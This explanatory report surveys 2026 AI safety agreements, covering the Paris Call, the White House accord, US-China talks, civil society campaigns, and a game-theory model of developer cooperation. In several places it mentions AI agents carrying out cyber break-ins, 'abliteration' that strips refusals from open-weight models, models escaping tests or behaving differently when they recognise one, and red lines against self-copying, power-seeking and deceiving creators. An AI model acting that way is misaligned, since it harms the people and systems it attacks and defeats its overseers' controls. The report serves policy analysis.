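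The second concerns responsibility. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to provide fail-safe ways to shut down any operations "within their control", even when a model is still in training or only their own staff use it. Covering unreleased models matters because the summer's break-ins happened while companies were testing their models. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses borders.

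Because the promise is limited to what is "within their control", Mistral can reasonably argue that, after it releases the weights of its flagship model, the promise covers its own servers and not the copies on other people's computers. Developers also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a way of editing an open-weight model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but promise no specific measures to prevent it. The same clause defends the benefits of open-weight development and seems to have been written so that open-weight developers could sign.

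The third commitment covers sharing information and early warnings about serious cyber incidents, cases in which developers lose control of an AI system, and other early signs of serious harm, whether among companies, among governments, or between the two. However, the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They do not say what a company must report, to whom, or how soon, so Macron overstated what the text requires when he counted better sharing of alerts among the commitments he had obtained. The firmest promise comes from governments, which commit to offering whistleblowers a secure and confidential channel.

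### Who signed in Paris?

Two lists of the Paris signatories from 10 November differ. Stanciuc counted six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch government also lists Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia, but only Stanciuc includes a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan.

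The Dutch list is more reliable on which governments signed, because the Netherlands was itself a signatory. It is less conclusive about Sakana AI, because the Dutch government published its page in the morning and Stanciuc's article appeared that evening. The company may have joined in between, or one of the lists may contain a mistake. Neither list includes Google, Meta or xAI, so this doubt does not affect the main comparison. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, was among the research groups that supported the declaration.

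The British government, which had found the declaration at Macron's 2025 summit too vague to sign, signed this more concrete one. Four of the G7's seven governments signed. The United States, Germany and Italy did not, although a German company, Black Forest Labs, and an Italian one, Domyn, did. China did not sign either.

### CeSIA's criticism

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

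The text contains no penalties or deadlines, and no threshold above which a developer must stop. It also does not say who would build the common framework or by when. Developers promise to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company could keep the promise without changing anything. In Seoul, two and a half years earlier, companies had at least promised to write down their own limits and not to develop a model if they could not keep it within them.

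The signatories could fairly answer that the Paris Call builds on the Seoul commitments rather than replacing them. Shared limits would also require comparable public test results, since governments can't enforce a common threshold if every company measures risk differently. That defence depends on somebody building the framework and the repository.

### The two texts compared

The table sets Mascellino's account of the accord beside the Dutch government's copy of the Paris Call.

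| Subject | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring inside the company | Controls on capabilities and alignment, and a second team to check them | Developers recognise the importance of continuous risk management and real-time monitoring |
| Outside checks | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | Independent evaluators assess models "where appropriate" |
| Board or governance | An independent board committee | Developers will work on a clear structure with independent oversight |
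| Shutdown | No specific promise | Mechanisms to shut down operations within the developer's control |
| Publication | Audit reports go to the board | Developers disclose capabilities and known risks; signatories publish non-sensitive test results |
| Incidents | The company must fix problems that it or its auditors find | Signatories support sharing information on serious incidents with governments and other companies |
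| Open weights | No specific provision | Developers acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards |
| Role of governments | Congress might turn the steps into law later | National authorities set or recognise standards and oversee compliance |
| Penalties and deadlines | None | None |

Each text is stricter in some respects. The Washington accord is firmer about how a company should organise itself, and its provision for an external audit lacks the qualifications in the Paris Call. A company that mainly wanted to keep outsiders away from its safety controls would therefore have more reason to avoid the Washington accord. The Paris Call is stricter about a company's dealings with everyone else. Under it, a company has to tell the public about known risks, accept oversight by public authorities and be able to shut its systems down.

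The Washington and Paris promises are also compatible, so Google and Meta did not have to choose between them. A company could show its external audit to a national authority, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted both sets of promises.

### What explains the different signatories?

The best explanation for Meta's signature in Washington is that Zuckerberg drafted the accord. He could leave out anything he did not want to promise, and he would have looked foolish if he had then refused to sign. The accord also relies on auditors appointed by the companies, which suits his view that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products. Kinnard reports that Huang shares this view. Zuckerberg's authorship does much less to explain why Google signed a competitor's draft in September but not the French president's in November.

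The US government had more to offer the companies, and more to threaten them with, than Macron did. Over the summer, it had twice restricted or delayed access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. It could also help the companies build data centres, which many communities oppose. On the day of the lunch, Trump promised never to stifle the technology, and said that the executives had agreed to ease local opposition by supporting schools or reducing energy costs. An American company therefore had good commercial reasons to please him. The European Commission, not Macron, enforces the AI Act on the largest models, and signing his declaration does not exempt a company from it.

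This helps to explain why so many chief executives came to lunch, but not who signed. Nadella and Bezos were under the same pressure at the lunch, and neither signed for his company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had no more reason than Google or Meta to please Macron. Only Mistral, which has its headquarters in Paris, clearly fits this explanation.

The Paris Call could plausibly have put Meta off because it commits companies to accept standards and oversight from public authorities. Under the Washington accord, a company answers to its own board and an auditor that it appoints. Meta's choice fits its record of accepting the Seoul commitments and refusing the European code. Its open-weight models are a poor explanation, because the Paris text protects open-weight development and Mistral and Hugging Face both signed it.

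The content of the Paris Call does not explain Google's decision not to sign it very well. Google signed the whole European code, so it already gives the European Commission much more information about its safety work than the Paris Call would require. A public repository of test results could revive Google's 2025 worry that the code might expose trade secrets, but the Paris text covers only non-sensitive findings, and OpenAI and Anthropic have similar secrets to protect. The clause on responsibility for large-scale damage does not seem to have been an obstacle in itself either, since OpenAI signed even though, according to Duball, it was already facing a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The content does not explain xAI's decision any better, because xAI had accepted the safety chapter of the European code while rejecting the others.

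The US government's dislike of international rules is another possible explanation. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported. The United States nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. The Paris Call contains several, including oversight by national authorities, and the United States did not sign it, although Bessent took part in the meeting.

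Fear of angering the American government probably doesn't explain why Google and Meta didn't sign in Paris, since OpenAI and Microsoft did, as did Britain and Japan, two of America's closest allies. Anthropic also signed, but that is weaker evidence because Amodei was already unpopular with Trump's supporters and had less goodwill to lose. The American position more likely gave an excuse to companies that already wanted to stay away, as Meta probably did. It is less clear why Google would have needed an excuse, since it had signed the European code in 2025 despite American opposition.

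Timing might have mattered, because a company that had just promised new audits in Washington could have felt that it had done enough for one autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently did not feel this way, but they also had more trust to restore, because they had disclosed some of the summer's most serious incidents. Meta had disclosed one too, so the need to restore trust does not fully explain why the companies acted differently.

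Alternatively, Google or xAI may not have finished considering the text. The lists date from within about a day of the meeting, and companies and countries have joined earlier agreements months late. This explanation is more plausible for Google than for Meta. Google has signed nearly every major text that its rivals have, and it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on a joint standards body when those two signed in Paris.

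## Do Chinese developers take part?

Chinese developers have attended the same summits as their American rivals, and three of them signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other large Chinese companies instead made joint promises in China, through an industry alliance close to the state. No Chinese company signed the White House accord or the Paris Call in 2026. The American and Chinese governments resumed talks on AI that September, but they have not publicly given companies a role.

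### From Seoul to a Chinese text

China was only partly included at Bletchley. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at Seoul, though MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the people who created the commitments had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and concludes that the absent companies did not necessarily lack interest.

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published its own commitments. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-linked think tank. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Baidu and Huawei also signed, so the signatories included most of the well-known companies missing from the Seoul list.

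According to AGORA's summary, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) cover safety teams, rigorous testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and safety research. Both AI Frontiers and the Carnegie Endowment found them very similar to the Seoul commitments. However, AGORA's summary mentions neither a risk threshold nor a promise to stop developing a model that crosses one, the part of the Seoul commitments that would matter most to a competitor.

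A Chinese company probably takes less political risk by signing a text from an alliance close to its own government than by signing one from Britain and South Korea. It may also find the alliance harder to refuse. Rivals abroad learn little from the signature, because neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is known to have published a safety framework that those rivals could compare with their own.

### Shanghai and the new cooperation organisation

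China also holds its own meetings. The World AI Conference, held each year in Shanghai, is both a trade fair and a policy forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed an international body for cooperation on AI at the 2025 conference. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China launched this body in July 2026 as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries but no major Western democracy. The organization appeals to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate it.

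Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as criticism of American limits on chip exports, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. The organisation's members are governments, so it would not by itself bring DeepSeek and OpenAI into the same meetings.

Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes the association as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But China did not help found the institutes' international network, so American developers have little assurance that their Chinese rivals will face the same tests.

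### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists from China and the West have agreed on stricter limits than any company has. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior researchers together for a few days to discuss extreme risks and sign a joint statement. IDAIS lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Its best-known participants are Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

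The Oxford statement called for global action on AI safety. In Beijing, the scientists recommended red lines for all developers, including not building systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. The Shanghai meeting dealt with misalignment.

The Venice statement is the most relevant to competing companies because it sets out how governments might enforce the red lines. Under the plan, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, each developer would have to show the authorities in its own country that its models will not cross the red lines. Countries could then make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. OpenAI would answer to the US government and DeepSeek to the Chinese government, so the two companies would not have to negotiate or see each other's secrets. Each government would still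 need a way to check that the other was not being lenient.

### Do company staff attend the expert talks?

The most prominent IDAIS signatories are academics, and IDAIS describes its participants as scientists, not company delegates. A researcher at a developer could presumably sign, but the signature would not commit the company.

Track-two dialogues are talks between non-officials from different countries, held with their governments' knowledge. Participants are usually former officials and academics, but company staff can also join. Press reports in January 2024 described two private meetings in Geneva in 2023, where people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions. Staff of competing Western developers therefore sometimes take part, but it is unclear whether Chinese developers attended these meetings, because the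 Chinese participants described in the reports came mainly from universities and state bodies.

Think tanks convene many of these talks. Scott Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, runs some of them, according to the author note in Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Brookings, another Washington think tank, held a meeting of its Forum for Cooperation on AI under the Chatham House Rule on 23 July 2026. Its briefing for the meeting, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), is about relations between the US and China, but the meeting may well have had no participants from China, as there is no public sign that any attended.

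Private talks also can't do much without official support. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said in October that it "matters a lot to have the official dialogue", because Chinese participants need approval from the top before they can engage seriously (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

### The government talks of September and November 2026

The US and Chinese governments agreed to resume official contact on AI safety after a two-year lapse, Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. She wanted the talks kept separate from economic competition so that risks to human survival would not become bargaining chips. But the talks began during trade consultations, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*,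 2026).

Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said both sides would use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI".

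The channel could be useful in a break-in like that summer's if agents from one country attacked computers in the other. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

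Before Trump and Xi next met, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he announced a narrower result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

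### What the governments leave to companies

Nothing the governments have announced requires developers to act. This is a particular problem for the incident channel, because the developer usually learns of an incident first. If a model escapes from a test in San Francisco or Hangzhou, the government there can warn the other side only after the developer has told it. The public terms do not say when a developer must report an incident.

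Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which each government discusses a few incidents, some of them already public, before they negotiate detailed rules on disclosure. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, how to deal with models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build closed test environments that models can't get out of. Developers have much of the practical knowledge about all three, so an exchange between officials alone would probably be fairly shallow.

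There is no public account of any Chinese developer joining the discussions on AI risk. The American executives Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk went to the state dinner for Xi, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but there is no public account of them joining the discussions either.

Dario Amodei had proposed more at the Security Council that week than the governments later agreed to. According to Roytburg, he wanted countries to start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify one another's promises, followed by a global alert system. The US and Chinese governments have started with the alerts, which require the least trust.

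### Can American companies slow down without China?

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause only if Chinese competitors stop too. A meeting of American companies alone can't satisfy that condition.

It could still slow the pace, but perhaps not for long. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. If the lead is about four months, which is Mozilla's figure for the best downloadable models, two of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei proposed in November could be enough for Chinese developers to catch up.

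This calculation probably overstates how independent Chinese developers are. They train partly on American models' answers, so they would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly. They are also short of good chips. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, and that China's own chips were probably "many years behind". He did, however, have an interest in making the export controls look effective.

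Thorbecke also disputes American executives' frequent claim that they can't slow down because of China. She thinks the strongest pressure on their companies since ChatGPT's release has come from one another. If she is right, an agreement among the American companies would remove much of the pressure even without a Chinese signature. It would allow a delay of months, which may be enough to fix a specific fault in a model but not to restrain a race for years.

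### Would Chinese companies make agreement harder?

One of the topics American developers most want to discuss with each other is how to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, and they could hardly do that with Alibaba at the meeting. They would also be reluctant to share details of their tests for dangerous capabilities, since a description of how a model helped with a cyberattack may help someone repeat the attack.

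An American company would also take a political risk by signing a strict agreement alongside a Chinese company. The US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems in the days before China's Wuzhen internet summit in November, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to chips, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. There is suspicion in China too, where a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

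If Chinese developers took part, they would probably also deepen the American companies' disagreement over open weights. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to use closed American models to defend against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Zuckerberg and Huang could cite this case against any rule that restricts open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have to respond.

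But other developers do not always stay away when a Chinese company signs. At the Seoul summit, all seven accepted the same text as Zhipu, though it let each company set its own thresholds. No Chinese company signed the Paris Call, yet Google, Meta and xAI still did not sign it, so the absence of Chinese companies does not guarantee that the others will join.

A firm limit on development would be difficult because companies would accept it only if they could check that their rivals were obeying it. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that China and the United States are ready for anything like arms control, because they see the risks differently and lack the data. He would start with standards and guidelines. Each government could apply these to its own developers, much as the scientists proposed in Venice, and American and Chinese companies could then follow similar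 rules without signing a joint agreement.

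## What part does civil society play?

Civil society groups have attended most of the large public meetings on frontier AI, but there is little evidence that they changed what companies promised there. Researchers and AI safety organisations got most of the seats, and unions got very few. In 2026 many groups turned to campaigns aimed at governments, and some demanded that companies stop developing frontier AI altogether.

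### Who had a seat

The best records of civil society's attendance are the official lists of organisations at Bletchley and Seoul. The UK government listed more academic and civil society bodies than companies at Bletchley, but its later list for Seoul has twice as many companies as academic and civil society bodies.

| Organisations listed | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 40 | 18 |
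| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
| – universities and their departments | 17 | 2 |
| – AI safety organisations | 6 | 2 |
| – trade unions | 0 | 0 |

The category "academia and civil society" was loose. At Bletchley it included a British government funding agency and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a developer. The Technology Innovation Institute, which builds models in the United Arab Emirates, counted as academia at Bletchley and as industry at Seoul. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, was mistakenly listed under industry.

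Only a handful of the 46 bodies at Bletchley campaign for people's rights, among them the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Democracy and Technology. The only bodies from developing countries seem to have been two Chinese organisations, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, and the African Union's African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Seoul again had two Chinese organisations and no others from developing countries.

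These counts overstate how much access the groups had. Only three people from civil society joined the smaller meeting on Bletchley's second day. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies and was on the Bletchley list, says the summits usually reserve their second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society groups present.

No comparable list seems to exist for New Delhi. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that the summit there recorded 600,000 participants. India let the public in, set up working groups beforehand and put civil society sessions on the main programme. But the organisers did not allow civil society to attend on the day Prime Minister Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*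 (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026).

The programme also had little room for the subjects that rights groups work on. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed the official events and the many side events and found that the organisers' talk of "democratisation" had not led to more space for privacy, discrimination or inclusion, Tech Policy Press reported. A rough keyword search in another Tech Policy Press article found "innovation" and "growth" throughout the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level sessions.

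### Two early protests

The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. When it joined, the group wrote that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. It hoped to help create ways of holding companies to account.

In its resignation letter, Access Now said that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that it had not seen the Partnership get companies to consult such groups regularly. It also found that members disagreed too widely for their joint papers to be of much use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric mass surveillance, and it decided to focus on that because more governments were becoming open to such bans.

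Terah Lyons, the Partnership's director, answered that it worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. This may be true, but outsiders could not easily check it. VentureBeat noted that the Partnership published its members' names but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to a policy paper, so a reader could easily have assumed that Access Now supported a paper it disagreed with.

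The complaint that Big Tech dominated the Bletchley summit came mainly from groups that had no place at it. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated it with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 5.5 million British workers. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the AFL-CIO among the signatories.

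The signatories objected to the summit's guest list and agenda. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and concentrated on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted it to address harms people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being refused a loan because of a postcode. The day before the summit, the groups that coordinated the letter spoke at their own AI and Society Forum in London.

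The official guest list only partly supports the letter's signatories. Companies did not outnumber everyone else, and two of the signatories, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, had places at the summit (Mozilla through its foundation). But the unions were right that they had no seat. UKTN reported that Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, had attributed the short guest list to the size of the venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting. That is a reasonable defence of leaving experts on credit scoring out of talks about biological weapons, but a weaker one of including no unions when 17 of the 46 organisations were universities or parts of universities.

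### Campaigns outside the room in 2026

In March 2026, a coalition of unions, churches, conservative and progressive groups and AI safety organisations issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration. They had written it in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Its 33 principles range from general ones, such as keeping humans in charge, to specific ones, such as labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms. Its endorsers include Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

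The Future of Life Institute, which announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), had earlier brought rival developers together at Puerto Rico and Asilomar. This time it left them out, or they stayed away. The declaration's website shows 42 supporting organisations, none of them a frontier developer. Their absence probably made stronger wording possible. It is hard to imagine criminal liability for executives getting past the 90% threshold at Asilomar, where many of the guests were company staff.

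The coalition also published a poll in which 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Few developers would disagree with that, so the figure is poor evidence of support for the more demanding principles. Later in 2026, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organisations on four continents. It coordinates policy work and wants to involve countries other than the United States and China.

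The September statements by Dario Amodei and his rivals divided civil society groups less than one might expect. Two days after Amodei's essay, Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that people should not trust the industry to regulate itself but should believe its warnings about the danger (*don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026)). Greer wanted strict regulation that also dealt with the harm companies had already done.

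On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, a group of civil society organisations called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the size of the group in its title. The signatories work on labour rights, racial and gender justice, education and the environment as well as digital rights, and they include Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom organisation. They asked investors to stop financing frontier models too. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement, which sets five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

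1. Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, against internationally agreed standards on safety and human rights.
2. Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
3. Companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to people and the environment, and their executives can face criminal charges.
4. Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun containment.
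5. Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The signatories wrote that "voluntary commitments are not enough", because companies speed up again after each warning. The accord signed that day illustrates their point fairly well, because it leaves each company to hire its own auditor. The conditions of the signatories' proposed moratorium would make failed tests public and bar the sale of any model without a certificate. The signatories are much less clear about how to achieve this. They want governments to impose a moratorium first and negotiate a binding treaty afterwards, but no government appears to have taken up the proposal.

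The Team Human campaign, whose launch Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in October, targets a mass audience. Popular video makers such as Mark Rober and the Kurzgesagt channel lead it and ask followers to sign a two-sentence call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes that governments track AI chips as they track nuclear materials, and that an international watchdog check that countries comply. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn.

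The Team Human campaign advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers. That figure reflects its reach rather than its support, since many people subscribe to several of these channels and most have presumably signed nothing. The campaign is also closer to the developers than the moratorium's signatories are. It cites the employees' letter and the four company heads' call for a slowdown as reasons for governments to act.

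### Has civil society changed an agreed text?

There is no clear public case of civil society groups getting the wording changed in a text that developers signed. The EU code is the most likely example, because its drafting was open to these groups, but the final text doesn't show whose comments influenced it.

Of the governments' texts, the New Delhi Declaration comes closest to what the Bletchley letter asked for in 2023. It formally recognises that groups outside government should take part in governing AI. Hickok and colleagues think that the gradual opening of the summits helped bring equity and inclusivity into the discussion, but they do not trace the declaration's wording to any particular demand. India also had its own reasons to present itself as the host of a more inclusive summit, and the recognition required nothing further of the signatories.

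The same declaration shows where civil society failed. According to Hickok and colleagues, its text falls short on human rights and creates no way to track whether anyone keeps the voluntary promises made at the summit. Both issues matter a great deal to rights groups. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* mentions an open letter about centring human rights in AI governance that more than 80 organisations and individuals endorsed.

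Charities have had much more control over wording when they ran the drafting themselves, as with the Asilomar principles and the 2023 statement on extinction. But neither text required companies to do anything.

### Does it help to be inside?

One argument for civil society taking part is that promises are more credible when independent groups witness them. The evidence for this is only modest. The strongest joint promise came from Seoul, where there were nine academic and civil society organisations, and a much weaker one came from New Delhi, where there were far more. The summits differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that wide participation weakens a promise, but it is hard to argue that participation made the Seoul text strong.

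Two outside groups, the Midas Project and METR, made the Seoul promise more credible by later checking which companies had published a safety framework. They could do this because the text specified what companies had to publish and by when. Neither group was on the list of participants, but the precise text was more useful to them than attending would have been.

The opposite worry is that a group's presence lends respectability to weak promises. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but still exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. A host can then point to the panels as proof of consultation. Access Now's experience at the Partnership supports this view, particularly since the Partnership rarely disclosed who had worked on a paper. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public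 trusts an agreement more because rights groups attended.

Some organisers also fear that companies will be less frank with campaigners listening. This is plausible, since an executive's admission that a safeguard failed could end up in the news or in a lawsuit. But companies have at least as much reason to hide such things from one another, and all seven developers came to Bletchley even though some of their critics were there. The argument is most convincing for technical details that could help an attacker, and much less so for the wording of a public promise, which everybody will read anyway.

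Whether a group should stay inside depends largely on what it wants. A group seeking a better test or a firmer deadline needs to be near the people drafting the text, but a process that requires the agreement of the companies concerned will rarely produce a ban, as Access Now found. Many groups work both inside and outside these meetings. The AFL-CIO's president sat with the chief executives at Chuck Schumer's forum in September 2023, and the federation signed the Bletchley letter the following month. The Center for AI Safety had a place at Bletchley and now collects signatures for Team Human. Some research groups supported the Paris Call, but another, CeSIA, told Stanciuc that it lacked enforcement power.

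### Arrangements that give groups more influence

Many groups from poorer countries can attend only if someone funds their travel. For the New Delhi summit, the Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre paid for four dozen academics and campaigners from such countries to come. The two organisations also held a forum for nearly 300 people and, the next day, a public meeting of more than 400 that included officials and company staff. The summit's organisers recognised the public meeting as an official satellite event. The visitors got an audience, but they could not enter the hall on the day of the prime minister's speech.

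A share in the drafting matters more to civil society's role than the number of seats it holds. Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks", in which officials, companies and civil society deliberate together instead of meeting separately, and a standard procedure for collecting outside contributions and feeding them into the result. If developers are going to sign a text, this would mean showing civil society a draft while the wording can still change, and giving written reasons for rejecting a proposal. Companies might still settle the text among themselves beforehand, and equal numbers do not prevent that. The Partnership on AI gave non-profits half the seats on its board, but Access Now still found that civil society's role was shrinking.

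Published minutes would make such private deals easier to notice. They would only need to record who proposed a clause, who opposed it and what replaced it, not how a model failed a test. A rights group could then show that it had objected to a weak promise, which would reduce the risk of appearing to endorse it. A company that says it supports outside audits could not argue against them in secret.

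Small organisations also need to know about meetings well in advance. The summits have no permanent secretariat, and Switzerland was only confirmed as the 2027 host during the New Delhi summit. A large developer can send lobbyists to Geneva at a few weeks' notice, but a union or a rights group in Nairobi has to raise the money first. Hickok and colleagues expect attendance from poorer countries to fall unless someone deliberately works to prevent it.

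## What decides whether a developer joins its rivals?

Civil society groups can press for a stricter text, but the text will achieve little if the main developers stay away. Whether a developer joins depends partly on what it expects its competitors to do, because most safeguards are worth more to a company when its rivals adopt them too. A simple model shows when that expectation matters.

### Two companies and one safeguard

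Suppose two competing developers are each deciding whether to hold back new models for sixty days so that outsiders can test them. If both wait, each gains *b* because an accident that would damage the whole industry is less likely. Waiting costs each of them *c* in testing and delayed sales. A company that waits alone pays *c* and loses a further *d* because some of its customers go to the rival. The rival gains *g*. If neither waits, nothing changes, so each company's payoff is zero.

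Each company therefore faces four possible results:

- Both companies adopt the safeguard, and it gets *b* − *c*.
- It adopts the safeguard alone and loses *c* + *d*.
- Only its rival adopts the safeguard, and it gets *g*.
- Neither adopts the safeguard, and it gets nothing.

It has to decide before it knows what the other will do. If it thinks the rival will join with probability *p*, it can expect *p*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)(*c* + *d*) from joining and *pg* from staying out. Joining is at least as good as staying out when

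*p* ≥ (*c* + *d*) / (*b* + *d* − *g*),

provided that *b* + *d* is greater than *g*. Otherwise joining never pays.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so any numbers are illustrative. With *b* = 10, *c* = 2, *d* = 3 and *g* = 1, the threshold is 5/12, or about 0.42. If the company thinks its rival has a 50% chance of joining, joining is worth 1.5 on average and staying out is worth 0.5. At 40%, joining is worth 0.2 and staying out is worth 0.4. Two companies that each put the other's chance at 40% will both stay out, although each would be 8 better off if both joined.

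A lighter text, with *c* at 0.5, lowers the threshold to 0.29 if it protects people as well as the stricter text would. If the benefit also fell to 4, and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to 0.58. Weakening a text can therefore make companies less willing to join if it removes a larger share of the benefit than of the cost.

If *g* is 9, the formula gives 1.25. No probability is that high, so the company never joins. Even if the company were certain that its rival would wait, it would get 9 by staying out and only 8 by joining.

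When *g* is 1, the companies are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each wants to join if it can be confident that the other will, so reassurance can be enough to bring both in. When *g* is 9, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by staying out whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint action to none, so somebody has to change the payoffs. The switch between the two games happens where *g* equals *b* − *c*.

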